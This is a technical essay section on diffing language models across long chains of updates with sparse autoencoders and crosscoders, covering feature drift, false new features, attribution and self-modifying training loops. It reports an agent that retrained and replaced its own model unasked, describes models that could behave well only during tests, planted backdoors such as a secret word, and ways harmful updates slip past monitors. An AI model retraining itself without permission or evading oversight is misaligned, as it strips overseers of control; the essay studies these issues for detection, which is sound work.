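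Another option is to identify a feature by the text it responds to. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia training runs. They matched features across checkpoints if their strengths on the same 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. About 50 features in each model kept a match through most of training. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, these features already responded to much the same text as they would at the end, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. The steady responses are unsurprising because Stecher and colleagues selected the features for them, but that selection did not require the directions to change so much.

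Matching features by their responses can also fail over a long chain. A feature's strengths could have a correlation of 0.5 between $M_0$ and $M_1$ and between $M_1$ and $M_2$, but zero between $M_0$ and $M_2$.

The model's later layers still depend on each feature's current direction. When Stecher and colleagues reset the 51 features in the smaller model to their directions from step 1,000, prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features altogether (0.90).

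A third check compares what features do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, alongside how many have similar directions. If the rotating feature still responds to flattering text, and strengthening it still makes the model flatter its users, then "flattery" is still the right name however far the feature has rotated. If its responses or effects have changed, it needs a new name, even if its old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

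A joint crosscoder, such as the one in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), doesn't settle the question, because it assumes without testing that a feature with the same number stays the same across versions.

### Turning, fading and overlapping

A rotation can be harmless or damaging, depending on the other features and on the layers that use them. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) points out that stage-wise diffing assumes that particular features have changed, rather than that the whole representation has rotated, and that such a rotation could be harmless.

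Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain forgetting through changes in the direction and length of feature vectors. In their model, later layers measure a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with a readout vector. If the readout vector stays fixed while the feature turns by 10 degrees per update, the later layers receive 64% of the signal after five updates and none after nine. Retraining the later layers can repair this readout misalignment as long as the feature still has enough representational space to itself.

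They measure that room by the feature's allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the vector of feature $i$ and the sum covers every feature in the layer, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Suppose it has one neighbour of equal length and turns towards it by 10 degrees per update. After five updates the two are 40 degrees apart and the capacity is 0.63. If the feature has also faded to half its length, the capacity is only 0.30. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, later layers can't fully separate the ones that overlap, so Masip and colleagues treat lost capacity as permanent.

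In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training on a new task doesn't move features that the task never activates. The features most at risk are those that the new task activates but uses in a conflicting way. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can also weaken unused features. Over a long chain, this could slowly weaken a safety feature that ordinary training data never activates. If such a feature lost 0.5% of its length per update, it would keep about 37% of its original length after 200 updates.

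Masip and colleagues also studied a small chain of updates to a real model. They trained a vision transformer on the CIFAR-10 image collection in five successive tasks, each with two image classes. They repeated this with four random seeds, trained a crosscoder for each run, and followed the five most important features of every task. The most important feature for the first task seemed to respond to image backgrounds.

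Accuracy on each task dropped as the model learned later ones. Overlap between the features hardly changed, but their vectors got shorter after the task that used them ended. To test for readout misalignment, Masip and colleagues built new readouts from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped with the others. They concluded that fading, the shortening of the vectors, was the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

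The pattern varied. Features in earlier layers gained capacity, and overlap increased when the model had to choose among all the classes instead of only the two in the current task. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and haven't tested whether a differently trained crosscoder would produce the same ones. Five distinct tasks are also a poor stand-in for hundreds of small updates. Still, a diff that records whether a feature turned, faded or moved towards another is more useful than one that lists it only as changed, because each kind of change needs a different repair.

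### Features that only appear to be new

The features that a crosscoder assigns to only one of two checkpoints are some of the least reliable. Reviewers would naturally start with them, since they look like things an update added or removed.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated kinds of text. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature lowers the reconstruction error of two models and adds a penalty for each, so its net benefit is twice that of a comparable exclusive feature. When places are scarce, training fills them mostly with shared features, and an exclusive feature is likely to be included only if it combines several concepts.

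The effect also appeared in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary with room for 1,024, but not with 450 true features and room for 4,096. Real models have far more features than any current dictionary can hold. The remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of the dictionary's 250,000 places for shared features and cut the sparsity penalty on those features to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The remaining exclusive features were then active less often and easier to interpret.

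Oddly, the two models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text in both. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning slightly changed when an existing feature was active, and the crosscoder recorded the old and new versions separately. A diff would then show one feature lost and one gained, even though fine-tuning had only adjusted an existing feature.

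The sparsity penalty can create false exclusives too. Minder and colleagues call one form of this complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the new model's activations and one of length 0.1 to the old model's. If the feature's strength is fixed at 1, the crosscoder chooses a decoder length $\ell$ for each model by minimising

$$(a - \ell)^2 + \lambda \ell,$$

where $a$ is the true length. The minimum is at $a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the learned lengths are 0.85 and 0, so the concept seems to be missing from the old model.

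In a chain, this can make a steadily growing feature seem to appear suddenly. If the true length starts at 0.10 and grows by 0.01 per update, the learned length stays at zero through the fifth update. The step diff for the sixth would show a new feature, and reviewers would look for a cause in that update, even though it added no more than the others.

The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features, one for each model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. The penalty adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors, so it is the same for two exclusive features as for one shared feature, and the loss does not discourage the split.

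Minder and colleagues fixed most of this with BatchTopK training, which drops the length penalty and instead limits how many features can be active across a batch of text. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak vector to zero, and splitting a concept uses two active features where one would do. To check the result, they took each supposedly chat-only feature of Gemma 2 2B, calculated the multiple of it that best fitted each model's activations, and divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Most of the 3,176 features that the ordinary crosscoder labelled as chat-only failed a version of this test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

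Even with more accurate labels, a reviewer who understood every feature in the diff would have missed much of what changed. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at a middle layer, added what the crosscoder had learned about the difference, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it had captured.

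### Small changes and long lists

Step diffs have a further problem, because a small change hardly affects a crosscoder's total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a loss term for the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \big\|(x^B - x^A) - (W^B_{dec} - W^A_{dec})\,z\big\|^2.$$

Here $z$ contains only the strengths of the non-shared features. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave these out of the term, so the shared features can't absorb the difference. The researchers also have both models answer prompts from a general collection, then run both models on all the answers. The fine-tuning makes the answers differ, and this makes the internal differences easier to find.

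Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with planted changes, including false beliefs, a secret word and harmful advice. A method succeeded if it found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour and responded to relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, crosscoders with designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on about four.

Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. They divided the length of each feature's vector in one model by the sum of its lengths in both, so 0.5 means no difference. All the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. If a step diff has a similar noise range, a feature whose vector grows by 1% in one update will be indistinguishable from noise, with a value of 0.4975 or 0.5025 depending on which model comes first. After four such updates, a comparison of the first and last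 versions would put the feature outside the range. This range comes from one comparison of one model, but any step diff will have some limit on how small a change it can detect.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, separate the features more strictly. Their dedicated feature crosscoder gives each model its own section of the dictionary, and features in one model's section can't contribute to the other's reconstruction. On artificial data, the dedicated feature crosscoder found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. When they compared models with different architectures, they found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controlled how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright. The copyright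 feature is good evidence for the method because they hadn't known about that difference beforehand.

Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs that used different random seeds, but narrower features on related subjects appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for initial screening, then testing each promising feature.

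This design could produce very long lists in a chain of small updates. Reserving 5% of a 131,072-feature dictionary for exclusive features sets aside more than 6,500 places, which training will push to fill even if the update changed only three things. In preliminary experiments on models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found "mirror features", pairs of similar features with one listed as exclusive to each model. The method is probably more useful when a company replaces its model with one of a different architecture, since the team can't subtract one model's activations from the other's.

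For slow changes, comparing with a version 8 or 16 updates old may be a good compromise. A feature that grows by 1% per update would have grown by 8% or 17%, and the list should still be much shorter than for a comparison with $M_0$.

Even a short list of changes can be hard to understand as a whole, because the changes can affect one another. Fifty changed features make 1,225 pairs, too many for a reviewer to test, so it makes sense to start with combinations that would be dangerous, such as less caution together with more skill at hacking.

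### A dictionary that fits well but is harder to read

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of SAEs on a real chain. The researchers trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B through five generations, each time using only text written by the previous generation. They trained control chains on the same amount of real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times the control's for Gemma.

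SAEs trained on the original models generally fitted each successive generation less well, relative to the control. In Gemma the effect was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Fine-tuning the SAEs on each generation corrected most of the reconstruction error in both models.

In Pythia, however, the individual features had become less informative. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the SAE's features. Classifiers that used every feature did about as well as in the control, but those that used only the best one, two or five did worse. Fine-tuning the SAE didn't fix this. The information was still in the SAE's features but had spread over more of them.

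Reconstruction quality can't detect this kind of change. Suppose one dictionary represents flattery as (1, 0) and legal language as (0, 1). Another has the features (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are the same pair of axes at a different angle. Both can rebuild every activation in the plane. But pure flattery activates one feature in the original dictionary and both features in the other, each at a strength of 0.71. Reviewers who used the second dictionary would see two vague features instead of a clear one. (Gupte and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, which is simpler than an SAE because it has no sparsity and allows negative strengths. For a real SAE it shows what can happen, not what must.)

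It's unclear how common this problem is, because Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after its SAEs were fine-tuned, and each chain was run only once. Training only on a model's own output is also harsher than most real updates. But a team that fine-tunes its SAE along a chain should check how well a few individual features pick out known concepts, in addition to measuring how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

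### Why lists of features don't add up

The signed changes in an activation add up exactly along a chain, but lists of changed features don't. For example, a diff that lists a feature only if its strength on the probe set changes by at least 5 units will miss smaller changes that add up over many updates.

| Feature | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Total | Step lists | Cumulative list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
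| Flattery | +3 | +3 | +3 | +9 | Never | Yes |
| Legal language | +8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | Twice | No |
| Caution | −6 | +4 | +4 | +2 | Once | No |

Together, the three step lists contain legal language and caution, while the cumulative list contains only flattery. The step lists are also misleading about caution because they include only the drop at the first update, although the model ends up slightly more cautious than it began.

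A team can avoid losing small changes that add up over many updates by storing the signed change in every feature at each update, however small, and applying the threshold only to the total. This requires every measurement to use the same frozen dictionary.

In a two-week research project, Jacob and Santiago trained an SAE directly on the difference between the activations of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. One of its features appeared to suppress a word. In one test, the model continued a greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of responses, and strengthening the feature reduced this to 2%. Signs therefore matter, because a list of only what fine-tuning had added would misrepresent this feature.

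Even when an SAE is trained on differences, the features it finds at each step don't necessarily add up to those it finds in the total difference. The differences themselves add up, but the SAE sets weak features to zero, so a change too weak to register in any single step can appear in the SAE's output for the total.

### Do readable steps make a readable total?

Someone might argue that if people can read every step diff, they can also read the whole change. The argument needs four premises:

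1. Each step diff is short enough for a person to read.
2. The step diffs leave out nothing important.
3. A feature's name means the same thing at every step.
4. The effects of the updates simply add up.

If all four are true, reviewers who have read every step diff know how the latest version differs from $M_0$.

Some evidence suggests that the diff for a single update can be short. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, one to three features were usually enough to explain a planted change. An ordinary update might affect more, but at five minutes per feature, a reviewer could check 20 in 100 minutes, which fits within Cursor's five-hour cycle.

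The diffs are much less likely to include every important change. A feature that grows by 1% at every update could be missing from every diff.

Keeping the names consistent is possible but takes work, since the team has to keep checking the responses and effects of every important feature.

The most serious objection to adding up the effects of updates is that they can interact. Suppose update 40 makes a model better at recognising safety tests, and update 70 makes it adapt its answers more closely to its audience. Reviewers might reasonably approve both. Together, they could produce a model that behaves well only during tests, and neither step diff would list that as a feature.

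Fine-tuning may mostly change how a model uses features it already has, in which case reviewers can at least describe the whole chain using the same set of features. The main evidence comes from *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the share of the activations that the SAEs couldn't explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

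The SAEs also worked when the two models' activations were quite different. Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly 13–17% of tokens where the cosine similarity between the activations was below 0.9. On these tokens, the SAE's error in rebuilding the chat model's activation was 30–70% of the error from using the base model's activation in its place. The base model's SAE could therefore describe much of how the chat model's activations differed.

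Galichin and colleagues then studied how Gemma-2-2B's chat version refuses harmful requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction in its activations controls refusal. They rebuilt this direction from 64 features of the base model's SAE, choosing the features most active in the chat model on harmful requests. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true one. Even so, removing it from the chat model's activations cut the safety score on harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Features chosen by their activity in the base model worked much less well, and only five of them were among the 64 chosen using the chat model.

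Kassem and colleagues found something similar with harmful advice. When they strengthened their main feature in the original model, the model gave misaligned answers it normally wouldn't, so the feature could already produce such answers before fine-tuning.

This evidence supports the idea of a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't resolve the objection about interactions. Even if both parts of the test-recognition example involve features that existed in $M_0$, their combination would still be new. A cosine of 0.51 also leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. All these comparisons cover a single round of fine-tuning or the whole change from a base model to a chat model, not a series of updates.

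Reusing a feature can also make its old name wrong. On the tokens where the activations differed, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues treat a feature as the same if it keeps its direction, even when it responds to different text, while Stecher and colleagues let the direction change as long as the responses stay similar. A feature that used to respond to legal warnings and now responds to harmful requests has either drifted or become a different feature, depending on the definition. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish new features from old ones that now activate in different contexts.

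I don't think the argument justifies skipping cumulative diffs, although reading the steps is still worthwhile. Someone also has to test the latest version's behaviour for combinations that no list of separate features would reveal.

### Tracing a change to its update

When a cumulative diff reveals a worrying feature, the team needs to know where it came from. The relative indirect effects in *Crosscoding Through Time* can show the interval between saved checkpoints in which a feature began to matter for a task. The team can then run step diffs on the updates in that interval.

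Even perfect step diffs can be misleading when updates interact. Suppose a feature is off until an internal score rises above zero. The score starts at −3, and updates A and B each raise it by 2. After A the score is −1, so the feature is still off. After B it is 1, so the feature turns on with a strength of 1.

| Way of assigning the change | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Step diffs, in the order A, B | 0 | 1 |
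| Apply each update alone to the original model | 0 | 0 |
| Remove each update from the final model | 1 | 1 |
| Average over both possible orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The step diffs attribute the whole change to B, but they would have attributed it to A if the order had been reversed. Testing each update alone gives both a contribution of 0. Removing either one eliminates the change, which correctly shows that both were necessary, but the two contributions then add up to 2 when the actual change was 1. Averaging each update's contribution over every order gives its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. These shares always add up to the total, but 100 updates can form $2^{100}$ different combinations, so a team would have to estimate the average from a sample.

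These calculations also require models that never existed in the chain. A team can remove update 40 from $M_{100}$ by subtracting its weight change, but the 60 later updates all started from models that included it. The resulting model may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to update 40's original effect.

LoRA allows a simpler partial measurement. Prasanth K K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, isolates an adapter's contribution as $BAx$, where $x$ is the input to the layer. If a team merges a hundred LoRAs in sequence but keeps a copy of each, it can calculate $B_tA_tx$ for every update on the same layer input, and the contributions add up exactly to the total change in the layer's output. This measures only the direct effect within one layer. Each update also changes the inputs to later layers, and these indirect effects can interact.

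Slow drift may not come from any single update. If flattery grew by 1% at each of 100 updates, undoing any one of them would barely help. The team should instead look for something the updates had in common, such as their data or their reward. Cursor did this when it changed the reward that was making Composer edit less often.

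## When the system produces its own updates

When people design the updates, a team that traces a harmful change to one update can look up the data and reward behind it. A self-modifying system may write its own training examples, set its own learning rate, grade the updated model or decide whether to keep it. A fault in $M_{40}$ can then affect both the next update's starting weights and its training examples. The team may not even know that an update has happened. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the security company Irregular, describes an AI agent that retrained and replaced its own model although nobody had asked it to.

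### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL was an early example among language models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT gave a model a short passage and asked it to list the passage's implications, which they called a self-edit. They used LoRA to fine-tune the model on the passage and the list, then tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

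Reinforcement learning taught the model to write more useful self-edits. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers did three short training runs on each self-edit, picked the one with the best average score for each passage, and fine-tuned the model to write more like those 50. Each round took 750 short training runs and about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B after two rounds.

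| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and self-edit, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and self-edit, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

In a separate experiment on grid puzzles, the model also chose its own learning rate and number of training passes. Updates in a self-modifying system may therefore vary a lot in size.

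SEAL's reward depended only on the current passage, so a self-edit was not penalized for damaging the model's memory of earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues applied eight self-edits in a row and retested the earlier passages after each, accuracy on them declined gradually but never collapsed. The standard error of each score was about 3 points, so a loss of one or two points at any single step would have been hard to detect. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for such losses to the reward.

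In November 2025, Zweiger told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off". Zhang and Li's 2026 chain of self-written edits had only four accepted updates.

### Longer self-training runs

Other experiments ran for longer, and most ended in some kind of decline. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns from solving them. They ran it for 200 steps on two Qwen models and, every ten steps, measured how safely each responded to harmful requests. Safety trended downwards throughout, although the training had nothing to do with safety. The published curves are smoothed, so the real decline may have been less steady than it looks. Each curve also comes from a single run, not from a series of released versions.

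Lin (2026) found in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* that a model can also lose the skill it is being trained on. Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models to write programs, with an automatic grader supplying the reward. In one 200-step run of the larger model, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell almost to zero. Lin also built chains of ten 20-step runs, each starting where the last one ended. These finished with an average of 11.8% correct, compared with 22.2% for chains that stopped each run soon after its expected peak and carried its best checkpoint forward.

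A system that grades itself can get worse without its own signals showing it. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, in which one model writes maths questions and another learns to answer them. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked in round 4 and was falling by round 9. Four signals from inside the loop, including the variety of the generated text and the spread of the rewards, fluctuated but did not predict the decline.

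Wang and colleagues propose a different signal. They fit a small language model to the text $D_{t-1}$ from the previous round and calculate how badly it predicts each token of the new text $D_t$, compared with the old:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1}).$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average negative log-probability per token. If $C_t$ is near zero, the new round contains little that wasn't in the previous one. In the R-Zero run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. But $C_t$ compares each round only with the one before, so it can miss slow drift.

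*Chasing Shadows* (2025) found a similar decline over ten generations of code models, each trained on its predecessor's output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that biases in how a system selects and labels its outputs tend to grow from round to round.

### What a filter leaves behind

If a system keeps only the updates that pass a monitor, the harmful changes that survive will mostly be ones the monitor can't detect. For example, a monitor that tests for flattery only in English might catch 90% of the cases in English but would miss every case in other languages.

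| Effect of the update | Proposed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 900 |
| More flattery in English | 50 | 5 |
| More flattery in other languages | 50 | 50 |

The monitor is useful because it removes almost half of the harmful updates. But among those that remain, the share it can't detect rises from 50% to 91%. This example doesn't assume that the model is deceptive.

The effect is stronger if the system also learns from its accepted updates, as SEAL did. Suppose only half of the harmless proposals raise the system's score enough to be kept, while flattering ones always do. If each round's proposals imitate the updates accepted in the previous round, the ratio of undetected flattery to harmless changes doubles every round. It starts at 1 to 18, so after five rounds undetected flattery is more common than harmless changes.

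How far this applies to a real system depends partly on whether accepted updates harm some unmeasured ability. According to Lin, if they lower it by $\mu$ on average, the expected loss after $T$ rounds is $\mu T$. If the increases and decreases cancel out on average, $\mu$ is zero and the ability fluctuates with no expected loss. Lin's models improved on their training problems but not on harder or non-English ones, which doesn't show that they lost any ability. The falling safety scores that Shao and colleagues measured are better evidence that updates do harm on average.

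The monitor's strictness also matters. Rejecting 2% of updates hardly changes the mix of updates that are kept, whereas trying hundreds of candidates and keeping the best one is strong selection, partly for luck on the test. Later updates may also undo some of the hidden change, as they partly did in Wu's seven-task comparison. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that tries many candidates, learns from the successful ones and grades itself. It is weaker for a loop like Cursor's, where people write the tests.

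One response is to keep some measurements out of the decision. If a test has no influence on which updates survive, selection can't favour changes that escape it. The separate maths questions in the R-Zero run were held out in this way, and they revealed a decline that didn't show up in the internal signals. Held-out measurements need to include cases the monitor doesn't cover, though. A second set of English questions wouldn't reveal flattery in other languages. Once a team rejects an update because of a held-out result, that test becomes part of the selection process, so the team needs other unused tests in reserve.

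Another reply is to store the references, including the weights of $M_0$, the probe set, the old answers and the grader, where the system can't change them. This matters even if the system has no motive to tamper, because a grader that is part of the system changes with every update and so isn't a fixed reference for comparing versions. R-Zero, for example, counts the model's most frequent answer to a question as correct. If 60% of its answers share the same mistake, training rewards the mistake. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such self-made signals as inherently biased and unstable. Protecting an outside grader keeps it fixed but doesn't widen its coverage.

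### Undoing an update

When a team finds a bad update, the simplest remedy is to restore a checkpoint from before it. This also discards everything the model has learned since that checkpoint, but sometimes it is still worth doing. Lin restarted training from the best checkpoint of the 200-step run, and after 20 more steps the model got 81% of its programs right. When Lin restarted from a checkpoint 100 steps later, the model ended at 0%. Lin tried each restart only once.

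Subtracting just the bad update keeps the later learning, but it doesn't produce the model that would have existed without that update. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway to a target. The bad update, A, has a target of 8 and moves the weight to 4. A later update, B, has a target of 10 and moves it to 7. Subtracting A's change of 4 leaves 3, but without A, B would have moved the weight from 0 to 5.

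In a self-modifying system, A would also have influenced the examples that B trained on. The only exact remedy is to rerun every later update. At Cursor's pace, rerunning 60 updates would take twelve and a half days, and the team still couldn't recover the conversations that users would have had with a different model.

Machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, runs into the same difficulty. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders. One dataset taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers then tried to remove its influence with methods that use only the data to be forgotten, such as gradient ascent, which trains a model to make that data less likely.

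The result depended on the order of the training stages. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 if it had come last. In most of the tests, the most recent stage was the slowest to remove. The effect of removal on maths accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between orders.

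Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the weights of two models that saw the same data in opposite orders. After $t$ steps of gradient ascent, the difference is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0,$$

where $M$ depends only on the data to be forgotten and the step size. The part of the difference that lies along directions used by that data grows exponentially. At 10% per step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models can't both end up matching the one ideal model that never saw the data. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, or that prepare for removal during the original training.

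### Writing to a separate table

Preparing to remove a change means storing it where it can be found later. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) does this for the N-gram memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the lookup table from Wu's earlier study. It keeps the original table $T^0$ fixed and stores all changes in a separate patch $\Delta$, so the model reads $T^0 + \Delta$. Clearing the patch restores the original model.

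A small network with 4.1 million parameters, the writer, decides what to put in the patch. For each row that a piece of text looks up, it produces a target $v$ and a gate $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With a single lookup, the row's patch becomes

$$\Delta_j \leftarrow \Delta_j + \beta\,(v - \Delta_j).$$

If several lookups reach the same row, their effects are averaged, which stops the patch from growing without limit. Writing requires no backpropagation. The saved state lists every changed row, its new value and how many times the writer has changed it.

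Wu ran the seven inflection tasks from the earlier comparison through this system one example at a time, for 35,000 writes in total. The table compares the results with those from ordinary training of the same memory table.

| | Ordinary training | Delta N-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers at the end, out of 448 | 255 | 125 |
| Change in accuracy on a task after learning it | −7.29 points | −0.26 points |
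| Drift on a task's own inputs after learning it | 39.2% | 17.9% |
| Drift from the original model, maths and code | 20.8% | 32.8% |

The model forgot almost nothing, mainly because it had learned so little. After the examples were written in, it gave 12 fewer correct answers in total, and it could reproduce only 23% of a sample of the examples. It also failed every question about long dialogues in its memory, answering each with "No information available". The patch does store some information, since having an earlier news report in memory made a later report on the same event slightly easier to predict. Writing a 23,000-token dialogue into memory took about 12 seconds, and the patches for such dialogues were 78 to 145 megabytes.

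The list of rows is more useful than these scores suggest. Wu traced most of the drift on maths problems to eight rows, which the model reads after a colon and a line break. Every inflection example contains that pattern, and every maths problem in the probe set ends with it. By the end of the chain, the patches on these rows were four to ten times as long as the original rows. Setting these patches to zero cut the drift from 188% to 2.9% at the second layer, and from 41.8% to 18.8% just before the final layer.

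Removing the patches also removed a benefit. They had lowered the model's loss on correct maths answers from 0.904 to 0.846, and without them it went back up to 0.902. The list gives the location of the change and the text that triggers it, but it doesn't explain why 5,000 examples of Northern Sami grammar made maths answers easier to predict.

Wu also proves that removal is exact in the plain version of the method, where the model reads each new text with the patch switched off, so earlier writes don't affect the targets of later ones. Zeroing any set of rows at the end then gives the same table as never having written to them. A second version reads its own memory while writing, so that it can connect new information with old. It loses the guarantee because what it writes to one row can depend on any other row.

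Even in the plain version, a team couldn't undo a single update by removing a row, because each of the eight rows had taken 35,000 writes by the end. To remove one document, the team would have to replay the other writes to every row that document touched, which it could do only if it had kept the other documents. Wu also advises against writing the model's own output into the patch by default, because such a lasting change could reinforce itself.

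### Gradients that leave the weights alone

ReGrad avoids a chain of weights altogether. A gradient is the direction in which training on a text would move the weights. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, compute one for each document and store it instead of applying it. When a question arrives, the system searches for the three most relevant documents, adds up their gradients $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and makes a temporary change to a small set of LoRA weights:

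$$\theta_q = \theta^* - \alpha \odot (g_1 + g_2 + g_3).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the fixed starting point and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step for each LoRA matrix. After answering, the system returns to $\theta^*$. Updating with ordinary gradients gave worse answers than not updating, so Su and colleagues first trained $\theta^*$ and $\alpha$ to make the gradients useful for answering questions.

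One experiment compared ReGrad with continual training on a growing collection of documents, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The scores are averages over three sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Documents added | Continual training | ReGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30.7 | 37.7 |
| 5,000 | 31.4 | 39.6 |
| 7,500 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| 10,000 | 27.8 | 44.1 |

The fall in the last row fits the idea that drift eventually does damage, but it is a single drop, and one of the three question sets didn't show it. ReGrad's rise is partly due to the test's design, since a larger collection was more likely to contain the documents the questions needed.

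Computing a gradient took between 51 and 84 milliseconds per document, depending on model size, and applying the retrieved gradients added 6 to 15 milliseconds to each answer. The main drawback is storage. With the smallest model, each gradient takes up a few hundred kilobytes, so a million documents would need several hundred gigabytes.

Two versions of a ReGrad system differ only in their stored gradients, as long as $\theta^*$ and the search method stay the same. A reviewer can list the documents added since any earlier date, and deleting a gradient removes its effect exactly, because no other gradient was computed on top of it. But if the team retrains $\theta^*$, every stored gradient will be out of date, and recomputing a million of them for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 23 GPU-hours. The team may have to retrain, since a $\theta^*$ trained on general questions lowered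 the medical score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 59.7 to 45.5.

Testing is harder because there is no longer a single current model. With 10,000 documents and three gradients per question, the system can form about 167 billion different temporary models. A reviewer could check each gradient alone and still miss a harmful combination.

A system that decides which rows to write or which gradients to store can still accumulate changes that its monitor doesn't detect. But if a team later discovers the blind spot, it can remove suspect entries from the list and test the model without them. So far this applies mainly to facts and text. Su and colleagues leave skills, such as using tools, to future work, and a loop like Cursor's still writes what it learns into the model's ordinary weights.
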